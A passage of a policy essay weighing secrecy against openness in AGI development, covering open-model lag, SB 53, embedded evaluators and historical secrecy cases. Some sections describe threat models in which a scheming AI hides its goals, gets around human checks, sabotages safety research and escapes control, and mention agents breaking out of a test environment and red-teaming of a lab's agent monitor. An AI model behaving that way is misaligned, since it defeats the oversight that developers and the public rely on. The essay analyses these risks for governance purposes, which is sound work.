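The real gap between open and closed models may be somewhat larger. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that some developers train their models to do well on the public questions. But the gap is still too short to keep a dangerous ability out of open models for long. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10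 months for most of 2025, and it had shrunk by July 2026.

The clearest case of a short-lived closed lead is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro published that model's weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks that the testers had built for practice attacks. The closed lead on these tests therefore lasted about five months.

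In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that such abilities could no longer be kept from malicious people. He was right that the abilities can't be contained permanently, but a temporary lead can still be valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards.

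How valuable it is depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix a share r of the remaining serious flaws each month, then after a lead of L months the share still open is

(1 − r)^L

If 20 percent of the remaining flaws are fixed each month, about 51 percent remain after three months and 23 percent after six and a half. At 2 percent a month, 94 and 88 percent remain, and the secrecy has achieved almost nothing. A lab that restricts a model for safety should therefore give it to the people who maintain important software and help them install fixes, because keeping it from everyone would waste the lead.

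Events in the autumn suggest that the preparation was incomplete. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the risks began to materialize with a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". He also thinks the strain on emergency security teams may show that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. Both interpretations can be true, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them.

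A short lead gives a developer less room to slow down. A three-month lead would not cover the six months of control work in Bostrom's example. Hiding weights also doesn't slow another closed lab that has trained its own model and may be only weeks behind. To slow down for longer, the leading developer would need an agreement with its rivals or a rule that binds them all.

A three-month lead now amounts to about one new model, but it might amount to many if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Secrecy would then make AGI much safer if the lab used its lead carefully, but would otherwise give the lab much more power. A sudden takeoff is therefore the strongest reason both for Sutskever's secrecy and for the fear of monopoly, so anyone convinced by one argument has reason to take the other seriously.

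### Publishing safety methods and withholding the rest

An obvious compromise is to publish ways of making AI safe and hide ways of making it more capable. The best precautions would then be available to every lab, including the careless ones that need them most, without helping any lab catch up. People have long disagreed about how to mix openness and secrecy. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that even people working on AI safety could not agree on which parts of AI research should be open.

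The main difficulty is that many methods advance both safety and capabilities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. The method helped AI follow human wishes, as they had hoped, but it also made language models pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. That success drew a lot of money into the race. MIRI's worry about probability theory was therefore reasonable, but withholding nearly everything by default, as it proposed, would also have kept a useful safety method from other labs.

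Publishing a defense can also help attackers get around it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news and to detect it. When the researchers used the detector to discard Grover's most obvious fakes, the remaining ones were harder to catch. A lab might therefore publish the idea behind a detector but share the working version only with people who need to run it.

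Labs can still often decide whether to publish a method by asking what a rival would gain from it. If the method makes a model safer but slower or more expensive, as interval arithmetic does, it won't help a rival move faster, and the lab should publish it. Labs should publish most accounts of how a model went wrong for the same reason. If a method also makes the model better at its work, the lab could first share it with other labs' safety teams and publish it a few months later. Open models are only a few months behind, so this delay would preserve most of the lead the lab could expect to keep anyway.

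The compromise works less well for safety problems that appear only in the most capable models. Bostrom thought that a method of control might depend on the details of a particular AI. If so, outsiders with a published paper and an older model could not test or improve the method. A lab could let selected outside researchers work with the weights on its own secure machines. This is slower than publication, and the lab decides who gets in, but it lets outsiders examine the model without releasing it to everyone.

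## What goes wrong when AGI is developed out of public sight?

A lab can guard its weights and methods and still tell the public what its models can do. If it also hides the models' abilities and risks, nobody outside the lab can judge whether its precautions are good enough. Hiding them is easiest before release, while only the lab's own staff use a model, and a lab close to AGI may have little reason to release its best model.

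### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, set out the dangers in detail. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI the year before and thought there was a good chance of AGI by 2030. He reasons as follows:

1. A lab will probably have AGI for months before the public hears of it. Kokotajlo guessed that labs typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it.
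2. The lab's leaders will want to extend this period, because they will fear a public backlash, harder racing by competitors and orders to stop. Meanwhile they will use the AGI to build still better AI.
3. AI will do much of the research, so the project will need few people. Only a few dozen will be responsible for checking that the AI is safe.
4. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
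5. This group will probably end up with superhuman AI that it wrongly believes to be safe.
6. If the AI does turn out to be safe, the same few people will have unprecedented power.

Kokotajlo expects the lab to tell the White House about the project even if the lab's leaders have selfish motives, because a president who first hears of it from a worried employee might shut it down. A president who already knows about the project, and believes that secrecy protects the technology from China, is more likely to consider the employee a traitor.

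The decisions would be hard even for honest people. They might have to choose whether the AI should side with the company or the government in a dispute. They might also have to decide whether to adopt a redesign, proposed by researchers, that would let people monitor the AI's thoughts but would take time and money and make the model less powerful.

The fifth step depends on the kind of flaw. Engineers can fix visible flaws as they appear, but an AI has a reason to hide some flaws, such as goals its developers would remove. Once the AI is more capable than its developers and has access to their systems, a single hidden flaw could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few.

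More reviewers would improve the odds of finding such a flaw. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of n reviewers does is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 26 percent with 30 reviewers and 95 percent with 300. In practice, colleagues who run the same tests and own shares in the same company may all miss the same flaw, so adding outsiders helps more than adding staff. But outsiders who can only send the model questions may never see the internal records that would reveal the flaw.

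The sixth step can happen without anyone planning a coup. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear that they will stand trial for reckless decisions if they give up power, and who ask their AI how to avoid it.

So far the labs have been more open than Kokotajlo feared. Anthropic described Mythos at length while it was not selling the model, and OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment. But both companies still needed customers and investors, and he expects the pressure for secrecy to grow as a lab gets closer to AGI.

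### Would disclosure speed up the race?

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race, and that the best protection was for well-meaning people to reach AGI first. He now thinks rivals will race nearly as hard as they can whatever a lab announces. He expects the Chinese government to find out about the work even if the American public does not. He also thinks events could be chaotic enough to tempt even well-meaning leaders to abuse their power.

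Kokotajlo proposes that a lab post its best internal results once a model reaches a set score on certain tests. The lab would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, though he does not want labs to publish their weights. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let its employees criticize that document without permission. Kokotajlo is less confident about these measures than about the problem.

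His point about spying applies better to China than to American competitors. In the discussion below *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a reader doubted that US labs spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the atomic bomb project. The reader thought disclosure would show competitors which research directions work and help them attract investment. Competitors could also train their own models on the leading model's answers. Careful labs might lose the most from disclosure, because a lab that spends heavily on safety probably also guards its secrets well.

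Another reader replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already. The public has more to gain from disclosure, because people can easily dismiss rumors as hype when there is no credible source. This reader also doubted that a company with a longer lead would spend more on safety.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the objection some support, since in it hiding capability from rivals lowers the risk of disaster when capability matters a lot. But the model includes no public or government that could act on the information, and Kokotajlo expects the main benefit to come from such action. A lab could also limit the help it gives competitors by announcing that an AI model has passed a threshold without explaining how, which would give away less than opening the AI model to 10,000 researchers.

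### Models that only the lab uses

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. The paper examines the period before release in more detail and defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it.

AI labs already commonly use their models internally before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. Stix and colleagues expect internal deployment to become more attractive near AGI, because an AI that can replace AI researchers may be worth more to a lab as a researcher than as a product. Keeping it internal also stops competitors from using it.

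An internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one. Labs train their commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also work with versions that comply with everything. Faults that customers never see do less harm to a company's reputation. An internal model might also have access to the lab's code and computing power, and to the training of its successor. Much of this is inference, because Stix and colleagues had little public evidence about what happens inside labs.

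Later events made their concern more credible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident involving Hugging Face happened long before the model was finished. Outside testers who received only the final version could not have caught it.

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. In one, a lab automates its research with an AI that is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The AI's early results are impressive, so the developers give it more computing power and freedom. It finds that getting around human checks helps it finish its work, and it sabotages safety research that might expose it. By the time it does obvious harm, people may be unable to regain control.

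The other danger is that the AI obeys and gives the few people who control it enough power to overthrow an elected government. Outsiders might see no warning signs, because if AI speeds up research by improving software, the lab doesn't need new data centers that would attract attention.

A rough calculation in *AI Behind Closed Doors* shows how quickly this might happen. It assumes that better methods now cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year. If AI researchers raised this to ninefold, a year of progress at the old pace would take t years, where

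9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½

Going from a 3-fold to a 9-fold improvement each year doubles the pace of progress, because the gains compound, though Stix and colleagues call it a tripling. Tripling the pace would mean a 27-fold improvement each year and would fit a year's progress at the original pace into four months.

Faster progress also widens the gap that a given delay leaves between the lab's methods and what the public knows. If the public is always six months behind, the lab's methods are about 1.7 times as efficient as those the public knows about at the threefold annual rate, and 3 times as efficient at the ninefold rate.

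Stix and colleagues want labs to test models for scheming before their own staff use them, and to limit who may use them and for what. An internal team would run the tests, and an independent board would decide whether to allow internal use. The board could consist of outside experts or, for systems that threaten national security, government officials. Selected agencies would receive the test results and agree on emergency plans with the lab. Stix and colleagues also suggest developing tests of whether a model would help with a coup.

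They would tell the public much less than Kokotajlo would, giving only a general outline of a lab's safeguards, partly to avoid intensifying the race. Reports to officials would help a government supervise a lab that might otherwise hide from it. They would do little about the small group of executives and officials that Kokotajlo fears, because the officials who receive the reports could belong to that group.

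Most current rules take effect too late to help. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties mainly begin when a company releases a system, although its risks are least understood before then. Stix and colleagues think the EU's AI Act might apply earlier, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. That reading is disputable, since the Act exempts much research before release.

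### When the government keeps the secret

A state project could be more secretive than any company. A lab employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit, but someone with a security clearance who reveals classified information risks prison. Kokotajlo's proposal that employees criticize the safety case in public could not work if it were classified.

Courts would also be a weaker check. Judges seldom overrule officials on what to classify or who gets a security clearance. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and sometimes a lawsuit cannot continue without that evidence. The D.C. Circuit also deferred to the Pentagon's judgment of the risk of using Claude.

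Even Congress might learn little, because the Defense Secretary can exempt an especially sensitive program from normal reporting and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Those few legislators couldn't ask an outside AI researcher whether the project's safety claims made sense. The White House would have the same difficulty, since Kokotajlo expects it to see every additional expert as a possible leak.

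Supporters of state secrecy can reply that secret work still has overseers. Cleared committees can question officials, demand documents and cut funding. Inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, can examine classified programs. Employees with clearances can lawfully report serious concerns to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. These overseers can also see details that nobody should publish, such as how a model would attack a power grid.

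This argument is a good reply to people who prefer a fully secret private lab, which may have no overseers outside its own board. It is a less convincing defense of secrecy from the public. A president can fire inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025, and the Defense Secretary can block an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds.

Congress could strengthen oversight by requiring the project to brief full committees whenever a model passed a set threshold, and by hiring technical staff with security clearances. But if the president ignored the committees' concerns, the committees would struggle to win public support without showing the evidence.

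### California's mix of public and confidential reports

As a compromise, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to publish reports on models they release and to send a state office confidential reports on internal use. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

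Each company must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

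The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, a trivial sum for a leading lab.

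Three months between reports could be too long if AI research speeds up sharply. If the next model took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, the third, fourth, fifth and sixth models would all arrive between one quarterly report and the next.

Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped and hurt nobody, the company would generally have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses could therefore go unreported, although they are the best warning of more serious incidents. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and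 that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted.

Whistleblowers could reveal some of what the reports leave out. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

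These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this group unclearly defined and notes that outside evaluators get no protection. Amendments also removed protection for contractors. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Whistleblowing may also become rarer as AI takes over the research, because fewer people will know enough to report anything.

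SB 53 would be little help with a federal AGI project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Written reports depend on what a company chooses to investigate and include, but evaluators who work inside the lab can look for themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting employee-like access.

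The METR team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

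The right to comment on redactions is valuable because readers cannot otherwise tell a harmless omission from an important one. METR had already done something similar in a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If research moves quickly, a delay could matter more than a redaction, because the lab might use a flawed model to build its successor before the public learned of the flaw.

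The work at OpenAI is also shorter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed with other critics that the evaluators got less access than Sam Altman had promised.

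There is already some evidence that inside access works. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it announced that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had found new vulnerabilities too. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the kind of information Kokotajlo wants the public to have.

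In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (September 2026) argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

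The October terms partly address this criticism, since Anthropic gave up any right to block publication. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but METR lacks those examiners' legal powers. Giving more people inside access also creates more targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026 but believes neither exposed sensitive information.

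### Who learns what, and when

| Remedy | Who learns | What they learn | When | In a classified project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports under SB 53 | Everyone | Summary of risks, with redactions | When the developer releases a model | Only what officials declassify |
| Kokotajlo's public milestones | Everyone | Best internal results and the safety case | When a model reaches a set score | Only what officials declassify |
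| Confidential reports under SB 53 | A state office | Summary of risks from internal use | About every three months | Possible, but to cleared committees |
| Whistleblower protection | Authorities or responsible managers | Whatever the employee has seen | When someone decides to speak | Possible, but only through approved channels |
| Resident evaluators | The evaluators, then the public | How the lab builds, tests and uses its models | During development, with a possible delay before publication | Possible with clearances, but without public findings |

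Confidential reports would be more reliable if evaluators or employees could safely contradict them. Evaluators can discover a danger early, but under the 2026 agreements they cannot stop the work. A law could give evaluators a right of access and require them to tell a regulator immediately about any serious danger, followed by a public report. The regulator would need the power to halt internal use as well as release.

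Classification would weaken all five remedies, but a government could classify only the weights, methods and details of possible attacks, and tell the public how capable the models are and why it considers them safe. If Kokotajlo is right that China would find out about the project anyway, hiding the models' general capabilities would mainly keep Americans from knowing about them.

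## What do earlier cases of state control and secrecy show?

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence knew more about the American atomic bomb than most members of Congress did. The Manhattan Project is therefore a precedent for Kokotajlo's fear that a secret AGI project would hide its work mainly from Americans. It is also the favorite precedent of people who want the government to build AGI, because the project succeeded. States have since hidden research on codes and germ weapons, and have funded open computing research. Economists have measured what happened to later research when someone restricted access to an invention or opened it up.

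### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over atomic bomb research in 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. His scientists tested a bomb less than three years later, on July 16, 1945. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion, or roughly $40 billion in today's money. That is about a seventh of what the largest technology companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

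Under Groves, the Manhattan Project pursued several methods at once, although critics expect central projects to try too few ideas. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so the project built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. When tests in 1944 showed that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, Los Alamos reorganized within weeks to develop another. Private companies did much of the work, and Du Pont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. This use of private companies resembles the partnership that Harris and Harris propose for AGI.

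Only the United States built an atomic bomb during World War II. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that France fell to Germany in 1940, and that Britain could not afford a full program and sent its scientists to join the American one. The United States had money, safe territory and many of the best refugee physicists. Its scientists could also use physical theory to estimate what a bomb would need, whereas AGI researchers have no comparable theory.

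Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that teams in many countries knew in advance how much an atomic bomb might matter. The Americans feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale program, but the Allies did not confirm this until late 1944. By then the American project had its own momentum, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because the original reason for the project no longer held.

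Congress funded the atomic bomb without debating it. Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, wrote that the money came from the Army engineers' budget and a general fund for speeding up production. When officials needed more, they mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders helped hide the funds in larger bills. Senator Harry Truman asked about the expense, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and Patterson added that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents.

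This secrecy later damaged the alliance with Britain. Officials had not told Congress about the Quebec Agreement between the two countries. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped most sharing of nuclear data with other countries, including Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Aschenbrenner therefore has good reason to want Congress informed.

Secrecy also created dangers inside the project. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know what they were making and were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The Army let him explain the danger to them only after he said Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

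None of this kept Soviet spies out. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts four among its wartime staff: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and the technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. Hall supplied data on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, says his reports confirmed those of Fuchs and were an important supplement to them.

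In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says the spies spared Soviet scientists from trying approaches that had failed for the Americans. He thinks the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, but much more slowly and at greater cost. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after the Americans. If spying saved them one or two years, as historians often estimate, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly to five or six years.

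Even with a stolen bomb design, Soviet scientists needed years to find uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them.

### Secret codes and public ones

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the published key to encode a message, but only the owner of the private key can decode it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the idea in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard.

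GCHQ did not reveal its work on public-key cryptography until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea in 1976 without knowing of the British work, as NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes, and three researchers at MIT published a method like Cocks's a year later. For the next two decades, GCHQ's secrecy hid only the fact that it had been first.

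GCHQ also saw fewer uses for the idea than outsiders did. Schneier observes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not think of digital signatures, which show who sent a message. He thinks people who protected military communications had no reason to consider the problems of businesses and private citizens.

US officials tried to restrain academic cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was acting on his own, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers might violate export law. Hellman presented his group's results anyway. In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, issued secrecy orders on a Wisconsin professor's coding device and a voice scrambler invented in Seattle, but it lifted both within months after protests. Some researchers later agreed to send the agency their papers before publication, though it could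 only ask for changes.

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to influence which encryption people used by promoting the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret NSA method and let officials recover the keys with legal authorization. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the recovery feature. The feature relied on a check number with only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try them until one worked. Few people bought the chip. An outsider found in months a flaw that the NSA's own experts missed or accepted, which supports giving outside researchers access to AI systems before a government relies on them.

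The NSA kept another secret much longer. In the 1970s, while IBM was designing the Data Encryption Standard, a code for civilian use, its researchers discovered a powerful way to attack such codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew about it. IBM strengthened its code against the attack and, at the agency's request, did not explain why. Academics published the method only around 1990, some 16 years later, so until then the public was protected against an attack it did not know about. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a short, 56-bit key was enough. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found such a key in under three days by trying possible keys one after another.

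Diffie and Hellman needed little more than paper to rediscover public-key cryptography. Universities would probably take longer to rediscover a secret AI method, because testing one at the frontier requires a data center.

### Biopreparat

Bill Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and soon afterwards created Biopreparat. It appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines, but secretly developed weapons from plague, smallpox and other diseases. At its height it employed some 30,000 people at dozens of sites.

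The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then, the state had kept tens of thousands of people working on banned weapons for about 15 years. A banned AGI project could also use civilian cover, since commercial models need enormous data centers too.

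The secrecy also made an accident worse. In April 1979 an army plant in the same weapons program released anthrax spores over the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson finally published proof that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

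The managers of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, did not answer to shareholders, customers, insurers or courts. The agency worked on weaponized smallpox, which a private firm would have had difficulty selling. This case weakens the assumption, common among people who want a state project, that a government will be more careful than a company because it has no shareholders to satisfy.

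The Soviet Union was a dictatorship without a free press, so its record may be a poor guide to what an elected government would do. But elected governments have also used secrecy to hide harm. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In 1947 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about human experiments if releasing them might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

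### Two state projects in computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project to build a computer that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts. The government spent more than ¥50 billion, roughly $400 million, over ten years. The researchers built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted them. Ordinary commercial chips had improved so fast that the special hardware lost its advantage, and AI later made most of its progress by learning from data instead of following logical rules.

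The ministry's mistake, which Hayek would have recognized, was to commit itself to one approach for a decade, while competing companies elsewhere could drop an idea when it stopped paying. Secrecy was not the cause, since the project published its results, welcomed foreign researchers and gave away its software in 1992.

Japan's Fifth Generation project may have had more effect abroad than at home. Partly because it feared a Japanese lead, the US government began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, which cost about $1 billion over the following decade. Britain also started its own program. An openly announced national AGI project could set off a similar race, even if the project itself achieved little.

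The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the American defense agency later renamed DARPA, did much better with computer networks. In the 1960s it was paying for expensive computers at many universities and wanted researchers to be able to share them. ARPA set the goal and supplied the money. A private company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the switching equipment, and researchers, many of them graduate students, worked out the rules for exchanging data between the computers. The first two sites connected in October 1969.

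The researchers circulated their proposed rules in memos called Requests for Comments, which anyone on the network could criticize. In 1983 the network adopted the basic rules that the internet still uses. The American internet companies that Thierer admires built on a network the state had paid for. In the early 1970s AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had declined an offer to take over the network.

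ARPA's network supports limiting state involvement to its lowest level, funding, and leaving the researchers alone. It is not a formula for success, because the same agency's Strategic Computing program fell far short of the machine intelligence it aimed for. Openness also did little harm in this case, because each new user made the network more valuable and nobody could have used its rules to kill thousands of people. Even so, the designers' trust in one another left security weak, and in 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disrupted thousands of the connected computers.

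### What happened to 11,000 secret inventions

These histories do not show what would have happened without the secrecy. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, came closer by studying the orders the US Patent Office used to keep inventions secret during the Second World War. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber. It canceled nearly all of them on a single day, November 30, 1945. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications in government archives. He excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret for longer.

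Gross first looked at firms and other applicants that had received at least one secrecy order in a field of technology where they already held patents. He compared them by how much of their wartime work in that field, measured in patent applications, the patent office had made secret. Having all of these applications made secret, rather than almost none, lowered an applicant's chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 by 27 percentage points, and a similar effect lasted until 1960. For applicants with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the drop was 67 points. Gross found no clear effect on large applicants or on those with wartime research contracts, which had the government as a customer.

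He then asked whether secrecy held back other inventors. Because the orders ended together, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, leaving out the government's research contractors. The secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to attract a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the gap came from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards. Secrecy seems to have prevented a few years of follow-up work, but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently.

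Wartime secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as terms from the other patents.

The orders nevertheless kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked the use of 1,143 new word stems from the titles of patents filed during the war. Stems from secret patents did not become more common than those from non-secret patents, in books or in the text of other patents, until 1945, when the orders began to end.

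Gross cannot tell whether firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents, although he thinks the large effect on small firms points to less research. His word counts cover only what appeared in print, so they cannot detect espionage. They would make the atomic bomb look like a well-kept secret until August 1945, although Fuchs and Hall had already passed on its design.

If secrecy rules on AI research had the same effect, the leading labs would cope, especially those with government contracts, while startups would give up or move to other work. The rules would then protect the largest labs from competition, as critics fear licensing would.

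### Genes and mice

Two other studies measured what happens when the owner of a discovery limits its use without hiding it. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) drew on the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project posted each gene online within 24 hours of sequencing it. The private company Celera published a draft of the genome in 2001, but charged companies for its data and made them negotiate a license for any commercial discovery. Celera's control of a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

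Celera controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for some time. By 2009, these genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and about 3 percent were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent. Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting, Williams also tested whether work on a gene increased when Celera's control ended, and whether genes it had controlled for longer attracted less work. She concluded that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

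The estimate does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company began competing with the public project, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. If competition led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, that gain could outweigh the loss on 6 percent of the genes.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied the opposite change, from restriction to openness. Du Pont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Academics needed costly licenses and had to report to the company every year, until agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

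Murray and colleagues compared 130 kinds of mice covered by the agreements with 2,041 kinds that were not. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite the paper describing its creation. After a two-year adjustment period, annual citations to papers on the newly opened mice rose by 30 percent relative to the rest. Citations by scientists who had not used the mouse before rose by 38 percent, while the 13 percent rise among earlier users could have been chance. Opening access to the mice mostly brought in new researchers, who took the research in new directions.

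*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no decline in the creation of new mice after control weakened. But nearly all the research came from universities, where people make mice for reasons other than profit. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a new AI model might react differently.

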